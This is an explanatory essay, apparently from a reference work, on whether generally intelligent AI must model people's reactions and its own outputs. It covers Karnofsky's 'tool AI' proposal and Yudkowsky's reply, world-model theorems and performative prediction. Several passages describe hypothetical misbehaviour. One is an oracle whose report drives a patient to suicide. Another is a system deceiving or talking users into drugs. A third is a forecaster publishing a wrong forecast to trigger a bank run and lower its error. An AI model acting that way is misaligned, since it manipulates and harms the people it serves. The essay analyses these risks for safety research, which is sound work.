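# Must a generally intelligent system model people's reactions and its own outputs, and what would that cost?

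## What exactly is being claimed, and where did the dispute begin?

In artificial intelligence research, general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many settings, rather than to do one task well. Researchers disagree about what a system with this ability must represent internally. Some argue that it must predict the world it acts in, and that this includes predicting people's reactions to it and its own outputs. Opponents answer that such predictions would take more computation than any real computer could perform, and that systems built for a single task, which do not make them, may perform better. The dispute took its modern form in 2012, in an exchange between Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI that later became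 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Suppose a patient with high blood pressure asks an AI system how likely she is to have a stroke in the next ten years. Based on the records of similar patients, it answers 20 percent. Frightened, she starts taking the tablets she used to skip, and her risk drops to 12 percent. A second patient gets the same answer, decides that nothing will help him, and gives up treatment, so his risk rises to 30 percent. (The figures are invented.) The system read the records correctly, but its forecast was wrong for both patients because their reactions to it changed their risk.

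### Four kinds of model

It is tempting to say that the system "should have modelled the patient", but several different abilities hide in that phrase. A world model is whatever in a system lets it predict what will happen next, including what will follow from its actions. It need not be a separate component, and a table of stroke rates counts as a small one. A world model can have these parts, among others:

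- a human model, which predicts what people will think or do;
- a self-model, which predicts the system's own future outputs or internal states;
- an output-effect model, which predicts what the system's outputs will cause.

A system can have any one of these without the other two. For example, a hospital might use a program to predict, from age and past prescriptions, which patients will stop taking their tablets. The program has a human model, but it doesn't predict its own future outputs or how they will affect the people who read them.

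Another program might draft letters to patients and, before drafting each one, estimate how long it will be and whether it will recommend seeing a doctor. Those estimates are a self-model, and the program could make them without any information about how patients behave or what happens to them afterwards.

As an example of an output-effect model on its own, suppose the hospital sends out two standard letters and records each patient's blood pressure six months later. A program fitted to these records predicts lower readings after letter B than after letter A. It has no self-model, because it takes the choice of letter as given. It also does not predict what patients think or do between the letter and the reading. The case is borderline because the patients' behaviour affected the readings, but a doctor could not use the program to find out which patients had thrown the letter away.

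Each kind of model can be full, representing every detail of its object, or partial, representing only some. The two-letter program has a very partial model of what its outputs cause, but that may be enough for the hospital's purposes.

### Karnofsky's "Google Maps" design

Karnofsky worked out his proposal a year before the public exchange, in a telephone call and a long run of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute. The record of it, Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011), contains the short piece of pseudo-code around which the later argument turned. Karnofsky had in mind an artificial general intelligence that would work like Google Maps: the user states a goal, the program displays a plan, and the user follows it, changes the settings or ignores it. In mathematical shorthand, the program computes

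b = the action a in A that maximises U(f(a, D))

and then runs report(b). It goes through these steps:

1. It reads the user's request and builds from it a utility function U, a rule that scores outcomes by how well they fit what the user wants.
2. It goes through the list A of all possible actions. For each action a, a prediction function f takes the action together with a fixed body of data D and returns the expected outcome.
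3. It scores that outcome with U and keeps the action with the highest score so far.
4. When the list is exhausted, it displays the winning action b, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

For the patient with high blood pressure, A would include taking the tablets daily, eating less salt and doing nothing. The function f would estimate how each option would affect her health, and the screen would show her the best one. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function had to exceed what people and computers could already do. He pictured it as the human way of turning data into predictions, running on better hardware.

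The program uses the prediction function f inside the loop and produces the report outside it, so it predicts what would happen if the patient took the tablets but never what would happen if she read the report. If f predicted as well as a person does, it would presumably include a human model, since many plans work through other people. But the design has no output-effect model for the report, which is its only actual output.

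In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a long critique of the Institute, Karnofsky made the design public and drew from it a distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a user. A tool's second step includes no instruction to maximise anything, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive or manipulate. He pointed out that nearly all existing software could run this way. He also suspected, without being highly confident, that considering and scoring actions is inherently separate from executing them in any intelligence. If so, a programmer could always keep the scoring and leave out the execution.

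### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky objected that the design sounded safe only because Karnofsky had described it in English. "Describe the consequences of an action to the user" has to become an instruction that a computer can follow, and Yudkowsky's best attempt at one was alarming. The program would model both the user and the universe, predict how closely the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and choose its explanation by that predicted effect on the user's mind.

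He found four components in the pseudo-code that he called "magical", by which he meant only that nobody had said how they would work:

- a way of comprehending what the user wants;
- a world model good enough to give the consequences of actions;
- a planner that finds a good action without examining every possible one;
- a function that explains the result to the user.

The planner is on the list because the loop over "all possible actions" cannot run on any real machine. Google Maps does not check all routes. Yudkowsky would have built it with a search method that skips most of them by estimating the remaining distance, and the faster versions of that method guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best. In his other example, the Rubik's Cube, a computer can work out exactly what any sequence of turns will do. Even so, it took about thirty years of mathematics and programming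 to get from the first attempts to a method that solves every position in at most twenty moves, and finding the shortest solution for each position remained out of reach. Yudkowsky's side therefore introduced limits on computing power into the dispute, and these later became the main argument against extensive modelling.

The explaining function has to take the plan's reader into account. If a chess program recommends a pawn move and its owner asks why, the true answer is a search tree with billions of positions. If an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, offers a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein folds as promised. Yudkowsky expected that after a dozen such answers, users would demand plans they could understand, and designers would write that demand into the program's objective. Whether a plan is understandable depends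 on who reads it, so the program can pursue that objective only by predicting how the reader will interpret each version.

A commenter, Viliam_Bur, had given an example of what might happen next, which Yudkowsky retold in simplified form. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The system answers that there is none, that he will die soon, and that the report is 99.999 percent reliable. It has predicted that reading this will lead the patient to kill himself. His death then eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the report accurate.

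The example requires that the system can predict how the patient will react and that its objective counts the result of that reaction as a success. Karnofsky's loop, as written, could not produce this answer, because it scores actions and not reports. Yudkowsky argued that reports would soon be scored too, and that changing the objective would replace this problem with another. A system scored on how good the outcome is for the patient might tell him something false that leads him to do the right thing. One scored on his happiness would have an incentive to talk him into taking drugs. Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

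Karnofsky answered in the comments with a more exact proposal based on AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He suggested a program that would compute AIXI's best policy and then print it by a fixed procedure that isn't driven by a utility function. A second fixed procedure would answer questions such as "What will be its effect on ___?" Yudkowsky doubted that fixed procedures could do this. He argued that AIXI makes its predictions with a vast mixture of programs whose internal representations nobody can read, so there is nothing in it to print. He also argued that a question about effects is really about the effects the user cares about. If a plan would free up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collection, people would want to be told, but the program could tell them only if it could identify that effect as one they care about.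 Still, he granted that a planning oracle whose thoughts could be translated for people, without any internal reasoning about what people understand, was "not unthinkable", though at the least hard to build.

That concession makes his claim much weaker than "explaining requires a model of the user". Karnofsky replied that programmers had solved the problem many times. Nobody can follow the raw calculations of Google Maps, he argued, but the route map on the screen makes them clear. The reply has some force, but the route map works because its designers knew beforehand what drivers want to know. They modelled the driver once and built the result into the display. Neither man showed whether that can be done for a system that takes questions on any subject.

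Karnofsky later lost some of his confidence in the tool approach. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled that he had once thought the tool–agent distinction a strong candidate to explain why experts seemed unworried about AI. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives two technical reasons for the change. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes, might make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning produces programs whose workings are extremely hard to inspect. He still thought the tool approach had potential.

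### The two arguments, premise by premise

Yudkowsky's reply concerned a single design. The general argument behind it runs as follows:

1. A system that can reach many kinds of goals in many settings needs a world model.
2. The world contains people, who react to what the system does.
3. The world also contains the system's own outputs.
4. Therefore a generally intelligent system must model people's reactions and its own outputs.

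Whether a generally intelligent system needs a world model at all is partly a mathematical question, since one can ask for a proof that every sufficiently capable agent contains one. Another mathematical question is whether a forecast can be right when people's reactions to it change the outcome, and how hard such a forecast is to find. "Modelling its outputs" may mean predicting what they will be, which takes a self-model, or predicting what they will cause, which takes an output-effect model. Even if a general system needs a world model, and the world contains people's reactions and the system's outputs, it does not follow that the model must include them. A partial model can leave out most of the world and still be useful, as a street map is without showing the people who read it. Some researchers have proposed oracles that leave themselves out of their own forecasts, and whether such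 systems are useful is a direct test of this inference.

In the emails of 2011, Tallinn made an argument to Karnofsky similar to the counterargument. He said that either the Google Maps system was narrow, and safe only because it fell well below human level at something crucial such as predicting people, or it was really a full oracle. In a later email he added that a narrow system leaves its owners open to attack through whatever it cannot do, and he put the chance that narrow AI would prevent general AI from arriving at significantly below 50 percent. Karnofsky answered that the system need not be narrow, but suggested that perhaps nobody would ever predict human beings very precisely, just as people cannot predict a particular insect precisely despite being far cleverer than it. He also expected narrow AI systems, working with human teams, to transform the field before any general system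 arrived.

In premise form the counterargument is this:

1. Any real system has limited computing power and is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world it models and smaller than that world.
2. A full model of that world, including its people and the system itself, exceeds the means of any such system.
3. A narrow optimiser, a system built to do well at one task or measure, avoids the expense by modelling nothing that the task does not need.
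4. Therefore narrow systems may dominate general ones.

Supporting the claim that a full model is out of reach requires explaining why a system inside the world cannot hold one, and estimating the resources needed to predict people who are themselves predicting the system. This would still not be enough for the counterargument, because its second premise is about full models and the argument for modelling does not require one, so both sets of premises could be true. To show that narrow systems are likely to win, the counterargument would have to show that partial models also use more resources than their benefits justify. Whether they do depends on how much of the world a bounded system needs to model, and on how well current AI systems already predict their own outputs and people's reactions.

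Skipping this modelling could help narrow systems compete, or it could put them at a disadvantage. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) quotes the essayist Gwern, who replied to Karnofsky that AI systems confined to pure computation in support of people would be less intelligent and less efficient. His prediction does not settle the matter for narrow systems, because he was writing about tools that do not act, and a tool can be general.

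## Does a capable general agent have to contain a model of the world?

A 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby appears to support the first premise of the argument for modelling, that a system able to reach many kinds of goals needs a world model. Their paper is titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", where a regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with a room. The proof is much weaker than the title. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that, under several strong assumptions, it shows only that a regulator which makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. Conant and Ashby then interpret that policy as a model.

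But the policy may prescribe the same action in every state. For example, a device that has to keep a room dark can close the shutters whatever the weather. Its policy counts as a model of the weather, even though it doesn't reveal whether the sun is shining. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) attributes this weakness to the task, because a constant policy can be enough for immediate control but fails once a goal takes several coordinated steps.

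Later theorems therefore assume success at harder tasks, measured by regret, which is how far a system's performance falls short of the best possible. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent's regret on a decision task stays low across a large enough set of changes to its environment, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. This holds whatever the agent's training or architecture.

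Suppose a program predicts strokes from the number of times a person visits the clinic. This works because ill people see doctors more often. If the clinic starts inviting healthy people for check-ups, the program will raise false alarms. To cope with this change and many others, it has to represent that illness leads to visits, not the other way round.

That theorem is about adapting to new environments. General intelligence also requires reaching new goals in the same environment, which is the topic of the 2025 paper.

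### The setting of the 2025 theorem

Many successful AI agents are "model-free", meaning that they learn what to do from experience and their designers give them no separate component for predicting what will happen. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no such component, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues concluded that the model-free approach is not a shortcut to human-level AI.

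Their environment is a controlled Markov process. At each step it is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action and never change. There are finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent observes the state exactly, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. In this setting, a world model is an estimate of the transition probabilities with bounded error.

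The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually, and it can also specify actions. A sequential goal is an ordered series of these simple goals, and its depth d is the number of goals in the series. A composite goal is a choice between sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions that must each succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault.

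The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions accordingly. The theorem assumes nothing about how it does this, except that it doesn't choose at random and that it satisfies a regret condition for every goal of depth d or less:

P(the agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent reaches the goal)

Here δ is the largest shortfall allowed, as a fraction of the best possible success rate. If the best possible robot could get the machine repaired or reported in half of all cases, a robot with δ = 0.2 must do so in at least 40 percent.

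### Recovering a probability by hand

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Take the hospital with two standard letters again, and let a program choose which one to send. The states are a patient's blood pressure readings, "high" and "normal". When a reading is high and the program sends letter B, the next reading is normal with probability 0.6. An observer who does not know this figure can set the program goals and watch its first move. (The example is invented, but the procedure is the one in the proof.)

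The observer picks a number k and sets a goal with two alternatives:

- send letter B first, and then, of the next five times that letter B goes out after a high reading, have a normal reading follow at most k times;
- send letter A first, and then have a normal reading follow more than k times out of five.

The first letter does not count towards the five. It only commits the program to one side of a bet. After that the program has no way of improving its odds, since each of the five trials succeeds with probability 0.6 whatever else it does. The binomial distribution gives the chances:

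| k | Chance of at most k normal readings | Chance of more than k | Best first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.913 | A |
| 2 | 0.317 | 0.683 | A |
| 3 | 0.663 | 0.337 | B |
| 4 | 0.922 | 0.078 | B |

A perfect program switches from A to B at k = 3. The observer subtracts one half from the switching point and divides by the number of trials, which gives (3 − 0.5)/5 = 0.5. This estimate is 0.1 too low, and the program would have switched at the same point for any probability between 0.50 and about 0.69. With fifty trials, the program switches at k = 30 and the estimate is 0.59. The observer can reconstruct the entire environment without watching it by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

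The program need not be perfect. With δ = 0.2 it would still have to switch at three, because in every row of the table the worse bet has less than 80 percent of the better bet's chance. A larger δ makes the switching point less exact, and the theorem states by how much. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each trial consists of two sub-goals and the opening letter adds one, so a goal with five trials has depth 11 and a goal with fifty has depth 101. For letter B and a perfect program, the bound is 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Greater depth can also make up for poor performance. At depth 101, a program that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one has the same bound, 0.22, as a perfect program at depth 11. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that can achieve very deep goals must have an accurate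 model, even if it fails most of the time.

The bound is loose for rare events. For a reaction that occurs once in a hundred cases, the bound at depth 101 is 0.014, more than the probability itself. Agents with some regret or limited depth may therefore never need to learn about unlikely transitions. This is a serious gap in dealings with people, because the rare reaction may be the one that matters most, as it was for the patient whom an oracle's answer drove to suicide.

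### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful bound at depth 1. To find out whether this was a weakness of the proof, Richens and colleagues studied myopic agents, which only pursue goals that the next state must satisfy. They proved that even a perfect myopic agent's policy is not enough to bound any transition probability.

A short-sighted agent only needs to know which action is best for each target. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effect, so any policy is perfect whether the probability of a given transition is 0, 1 or anything in between. Similarly, a hospital program that has to choose one letter for the next reading needs to know that B works better than A, but not that B works 60 percent of the time. That ranking is still a model of what the letters cause, though a very partial one. The result shows only that nobody can reconstruct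 the environment from what short-sighted agents do, not that these agents can know nothing.

### The experiment

To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and queried them with goals of increasing depth, up to a setting of 600. They used a simplified version of the procedure, which uses easier goals and has weaker guarantees.

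With 500 steps of training, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 at depth 10 and 0.155 at depth 600. With 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, then levelled off at 0.031. The remaining error probably comes from what the agents learned rather than from the extraction. With 100 pairs of state and action, 10,000 steps provide about a hundred observations of each pair. If a pair has five equally likely outcomes, probabilities estimated from that many observations will be off by about 0.03 on average.

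All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret condition. The recovered models were still accurate as long as average regret was low, so the theorem's requirement of competence at every goal seems stricter than necessary. The researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it, and the procedure recovered that model from their behaviour, so the experiment is not evidence that model-free agents acquire models.

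### Agents that act at random or see only part of the world

Three papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. Nayebi proved a version of the result for average regret, as the experiment had suggested, and for agents that choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows random choice, but requires δ to be below one half. Otherwise an agent could pick a side of every bet by coin toss and still achieve at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing.

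Dropping the assumption that the agent sees everything is harder, and it matters more for modelling people, because a program sees a patient's readings and replies but never her beliefs. Cifuentes proved that the theorem still holds when states are hidden, provided that the goals refer to the true states. It holds even if all states look the same to the agent, which he admits is counterintuitive. He explains that after the opening move the agent can do no better than act at random, so it only needs to know which side of the bet is likelier. It can even reach a goal without noticing. The theorem leaves open how an agent could learn such probabilities about things it never observes. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent that can't tell any states apart can achieve them perfectly while knowing nothing about the world behind its observations.

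Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that the environment can return to an earlier point, so the agent can be probed repeatedly from the same history. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state.) They conclude that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must contain a predictive model of what it will observe. Returning to only approximately the same situation adds a small, bounded error and exponentially reduces the number of samples needed. The assumption suits a system that practises on simulated conversations, which can restart from the same sentence, but it is a poor fit for a real patient, who can't return to the state they were in before reading the letter.

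Nayebi instead asks what the agent must remember. Suppose two patients both have a high reading today, but one has had three alarming letters and now ignores them, while the other has never had one. If the right bet about the next letter is clearly "yes" for one and clearly "no" for the other, a program whose memory merges the two histories will lose at least one of the bets. An agent with low average regret must therefore keep such histories apart in memory. In this example, which applies his theorem to people, the program must register something about how each patient reacts, though it could be as little as a single number.

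His conditions also show that what an agent has to know depends on how its goal is worded. We generally can't recover the probabilities of future observations from an agent's simple yes-or-no bets on them, even if its record is perfect. To recover them, we must also have the agent choose between those bets and lotteries with known odds, and see at what odds it switches.

### Does the result depend on odd goals?

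The bets in the proof seem to test the agent's knowledge of probabilities indirectly. If an agent can reach its goal only by knowing whether letter B works more than three times in five, it is no surprise that we can extract that knowledge from it. Cifuentes himself remarks that the goals used for hidden states depend only on the one probability being tested, and on nothing else in the world.

This makes the theorem less mysterious, but the theorem is still not trivial. Richens and colleagues need only a small set of goals for each transition, and they expect that many other sets would work. Cifuentes reduced the goals to a choice between two simple sequences, such as having a letter work twice in a row or fail five times in a row. Ordinary planning often involves such comparisons. For example, the maintenance robot has to weigh a repair in which every step must succeed against going to look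 for an engineer it may not find.

A more serious problem is that none of the "eventually" goals has a deadline. The hospital program could take years to run its five trials without penalty. Cifuentes warns that his result for hidden states might not hold if slowness were penalized. Real agents have deadlines, so the theorems apply to them less directly than the word "general" suggests.

The theorem proves that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. It doesn't prove that the agent uses this information when it plans, and Richens and colleagues say so. The title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (2025), is easier to misread as claiming that the agent uses its model. The first premise requires only that the agent contain a world model, since the model need not be a separate component.

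### Outputs, people and the agent itself

Richens and colleagues do not work out what their theorem implies for the other three kinds of model, but much of it follows from their definitions.

The result implies that the agent models the effects of its own outputs. A transition probability is the chance that a certain state will follow a certain action, and sending a letter is an action, so the figure of 0.6 is a prediction of what one of the program's outputs will cause. An agent that satisfies the regret condition must therefore contain such predictions for all its outputs, except for effects too rare to matter for its goals.

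The theorem does not apply to Karnofsky's planning program if its users only want the plan that scores best in its own calculations, because its reports are then not steps towards any state of the world. If they instead judge it by the patient's blood pressure after she has read the report, its reports are actions like any others and the theorem applies. Nayebi's version for hidden states explicitly sets this problem aside. His agents bet through a signal that does not affect the environment, which does not weaken his proof but means that nobody reacts to a forecast.

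The theorem covers people only as part of how the environment responds. Between the letter and the next reading, the patient may open the letter or throw it away, worry, call her sister, or take her tablets, and the 0.6 combines the effects of everything that may happen in that time. The program has to get that number right, but it may contain nothing about the steps. It needs a model of people only if its goals concern what people think or do, for instance if "she took her tablets" is one of the states. Richens and colleagues list social cognition among the abilities that a world model can support, but the tasks in their proof involve a single agent navigating.

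The assumption that transition probabilities never change also fits people poorly. It requires the patient to respond to the fifth letter exactly as she did to the first. Including her memory in the state restores the assumption, but the number of states then grows quickly. If it matters which of the two letters she received on each of the last ten occasions, every blood pressure reading splits into 1,024 states.

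An agent can fully satisfy the theorem without having a model of people. If an agent can reach every goal stated in terms of flasks, temperatures and compounds, the theorem guarantees that it contains a model of the chemistry. If technicians sometimes leave the laboratory door open, they appear in that model as a small chance that the temperature will drop. The agent is general only over the states in its list, so the second premise of the argument for modelling, that the world contains people, isn't enough to show that the agent models them. The theorem requires the agent to predict people's reactions when its goals depend on them, in as much detail as the goals test. A system that can reach many kinds of goals in many settings will presumably have such goals.

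The third premise, about the system's own outputs, is only partly supported. Transition probabilities take the agent's action as given. With a complete set of them, one can work out what would happen under any policy, but not which policy the agent will follow. The hospital program must contain the information that letter B will probably lower the patient's blood pressure, but the theorem does not require it to predict whether it will send letter B next month. Its policy will determine that when the time comes, but it can have a policy without predicting what the policy will do. Nayebi's memory result does not change this, because the histories that an agent has to distinguish contain its past actions, not its future ones. The setting also places the agent outside the environment it models, unlike any real machine, so its own workings are not among the states it has to predict.

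The theorem also partly supports the counterargument. Richens and colleagues infer that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, and that low regret on long goals is possible only if the workings of that world can be learned. If people's reactions over many steps can't be learned, no system can be reliable at long goals that depend on them, even if it has no explicit model. A narrow system given such a task would fail too. This limit would not apply to a system that only has to pick the better of two letters for the next reading, because the result on myopic agents shows that it doesn't need to know the probabilities.

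## Can a forecast be right when people react to it, and how hard is it to find?

The hospital's two letters can work well or badly, but neither can be true or false. A forecast also makes a claim, and people's reactions to the forecast can make that claim false. A system that has to publish an accurate forecast therefore needs a number that will still be accurate after people react to it. Such a number may not exist, or finding it may take too much computation.

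The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. He thought that if the public widely believes a forecast, people will act on it and make it false. For example, a forecast of high wheat prices leads farmers to sow more wheat, which brings prices down.

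### When a self-consistent forecast exists

Two papers from 1954 showed that a published forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered the price of a commodity, and Herbert Simon considered election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out the argument they share. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome after people react to it. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. Such a P exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits (R is bounded) and a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump (R is continuous).

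The general proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but for a single probability the reasoning is short. The outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the outcome minus the forecast goes from zero or more to zero or less. If that difference changes continuously, it must be exactly zero for some forecast, and that forecast is right.

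Suppose a motoring service publishes the probability p of a traffic jam on the coast road next Saturday. More drivers stay at home when p is higher, so the true probability is, say, 0.7 − 0.5p. If the service publishes 0.7, the true probability falls to 0.35. The forecast is self-consistent when p = 0.7 − 0.5p, which gives p ≈ 0.467.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in forecasting social events is private prediction, which means working out what will happen if nobody hears the forecast. Palacio-Vera objects that their forecaster must also know R, including how far people will believe the announcement. A correct public forecast could therefore exist without any forecaster ever finding it.

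A correct forecast is less certain to exist in richer settings. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Contrarian audiences

If the motoring service can only announce "jam" or "no jam", it can't be reliably right. If drivers treat these announcements as probabilities of 1 and 0, the true probability of a jam is 0.2 after "jam" and 0.7 after "no jam", so the first announcement is wrong four times in five and the second seven times in ten. The self-consistent forecast, 0.467, lies between the two permitted answers. A service that may publish probabilities can announce it, and just enough drivers will then stay at home to make it correct.

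This only works if drivers react gradually. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the event always happens if the forecast is below one half and never happens otherwise. The same would be true on the coast road if every driver used a navigation app that avoided any road with a published risk of at least 50 percent, and no probability would then be self-consistent.

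The service can still make forecasts that are right in a weak sense by choosing them at random. Suppose it tosses a coin each Saturday and publishes either 0.499 or 0.5. There is a jam whenever it publishes 0.499 and none when it publishes 0.5. Over many Saturdays, its forecasts average about 50 percent and there is a jam on about half the days, so the record looks accurate if the forecasts are rounded to two decimals. But if the days are grouped by exact forecast, the road was jammed on every day in one group and on none in the other. A driver who noticed this could tell from the third decimal whether there would be a jam.

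In Palacio-Vera's model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers" do the same. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Both revise their expectations after each forecasting error. He finds that where there are many hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. Where everyone is a tracker, low credibility can prevent a correct public forecast, but if people fully believe the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even where a correct private one was impossible.

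Real audiences can follow a forecast rather than defy it. The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* found that voters are more likely to support a party if they learn it is gaining in the polls. It found no evidence that losing parties gain sympathy votes.

### Stability, optimality and retraining

Machine learning researchers came to this problem by studying systems that change their own training data. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative when publishing it or acting on it changes the outcome. In their example, a bank predicts which borrowers will default and charges high interest to those it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

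In their framework, a model with parameters θ produces a distribution of data D(θ) once people have reacted to it. A loss function ℓ measures the model's error. They define two ways in which a model can be the best:

- θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ), the data that θ itself produces.
- θ is performatively optimal if no other model θ′ has a lower average loss on D(θ′), the data that θ′ would produce.

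Testing a stable model on the data it has produced will give no reason to replace it. Another model, once published, might still produce data that were easier to predict, unless the stable model is also optimal.

The usual response to changing data is retraining. The owner publishes a model, collects the data that follow, fits the best model to those data, publishes that one, and so on. A stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. Whether the process gets there depends on a ratio that later papers write as

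ρ = Lβ / α

Here L is the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change, and the strong convexity α is the minimum curvature of the loss. Together, L, β and α limit how far the retrained model moves for each unit of change in the previous one. If ρ is below 1, successive models get closer together, and Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable point. If ρ is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge.

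For a single probability with squared error, β and α are equal, so ρ is the steepness of the reaction, which is 0.5 on the coast road. Suppose the service starts with a forecast of 0.7 and, each time it has observed enough Saturdays, publishes the frequency of jams as its next forecast. Its forecasts are 0.7, 0.35, 0.525, 0.4375 and so on. Each is half as far from 0.467 as the one before, and on the opposite side.

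Suppose drivers on another road react more strongly, so that the true probability is 1.1 − 1.2p. The self-consistent forecast is 0.5, but ρ is 1.2, so each retraining moves the published forecast further from 0.5. Starting from 0.6, the service publishes 0.38, then 0.644, then 0.327. At the ninth retraining the formula gives a value below zero. Since a probability can't be negative, the service publishes 0, and from then on it alternates between 1 and 0.

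The retraining procedure is at fault here, since a more cautious one succeeds. If the service publishes the average of its last forecast and the observed frequency, its forecast goes from 0.6 to 0.49, then to 0.501, and soon reaches 0.5. The service does not need to know anything about drivers to do this, but it does need to observe their responses several times.

### When accuracy rewards steering

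Suppose a rating agency publishes the probability p that a bank will fail within a year. The higher p is, the more money depositors withdraw, so the bank fails with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, because publishing it makes the probability of failure 0.5. The table gives the expected squared error, the average of (outcome − p)², where the outcome is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives.

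| Published forecast | True probability of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The self-consistent forecast, 0.5, has the largest error. It states the risk correctly, but the bank is then as likely to fail as to survive, so chance alone contributes 0.25 to the error. If the agency publishes 0, the risk falls to 0.1. Understating the risk by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the error, while the part that comes from chance falls to 0.09. The agency can therefore reduce its error by publishing a wrong forecast that moves the risk away from 0.5.

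It gains just as much by publishing 1, which makes the bank fail nine times out of ten. If accuracy is an AI system's only objective, it has no reason to prefer saving the bank. If the bank is slightly weaker, with a failure probability of 0.12 + 0.8p, the error is 0.12 for a forecast of 0 and 0.08 for a forecast of 1, so the most accurate policy is to publish 1 and start a run on the bank. The system doesn't need a goal of making the bank fail, just as the oracle in Viliam_Bur's example didn't need a goal of killing the patient.

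Repeated retraining instead converges to 0.5 from any starting point, because ρ is 0.8 for the bank, and 0.5 is the forecast with the largest error. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that this can happen even with a well-behaved loss function, and that the stable model can be worse than the optimal one by any amount. In their example, the stable point becomes the worst one when ρ exceeds one half, but retraining still converges to it until ρ reaches 1.

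The threshold of one half also appears in the bank's arithmetic. If the true probability is a + sp, where p is the forecast, the expected squared error contains the term (1 − 2s)p². When s is greater than one half, the error curve bends downward, so the error is lowest at an end of the range, even if the self-consistent forecast lies in between. On the coast road, s is −0.5 and the curve bends upward. The optimal forecast there is 0.475, close to the self-consistent 0.467, and their expected errors differ by only about 0.0001. The service therefore gains almost nothing by steering contrarian drivers, whereas steering depositors, who do what they expect others to do, cuts the error by more than half.

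Miller and colleagues point out that a learner must anticipate people's reactions to reach the optimum, because retraining leads only to stability. They propose estimating how the data respond to the published model, then choosing the model that does best according to that estimate. The estimate is a full output-effect model, because it predicts the effects of unpublished forecasts. A system can also find the optimum by publishing many forecasts and keeping the ones that score well, but this typically takes far more trials.

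Scoring a system on accuracy thus creates an incentive for it to acquire an output-effect model, which its designers have reason to worry about. Some proposed oracle designs are meant to remove this incentive. One example uses the training method in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, which leads to self-consistent forecasts.

### Calibrated forecasts from feedback alone

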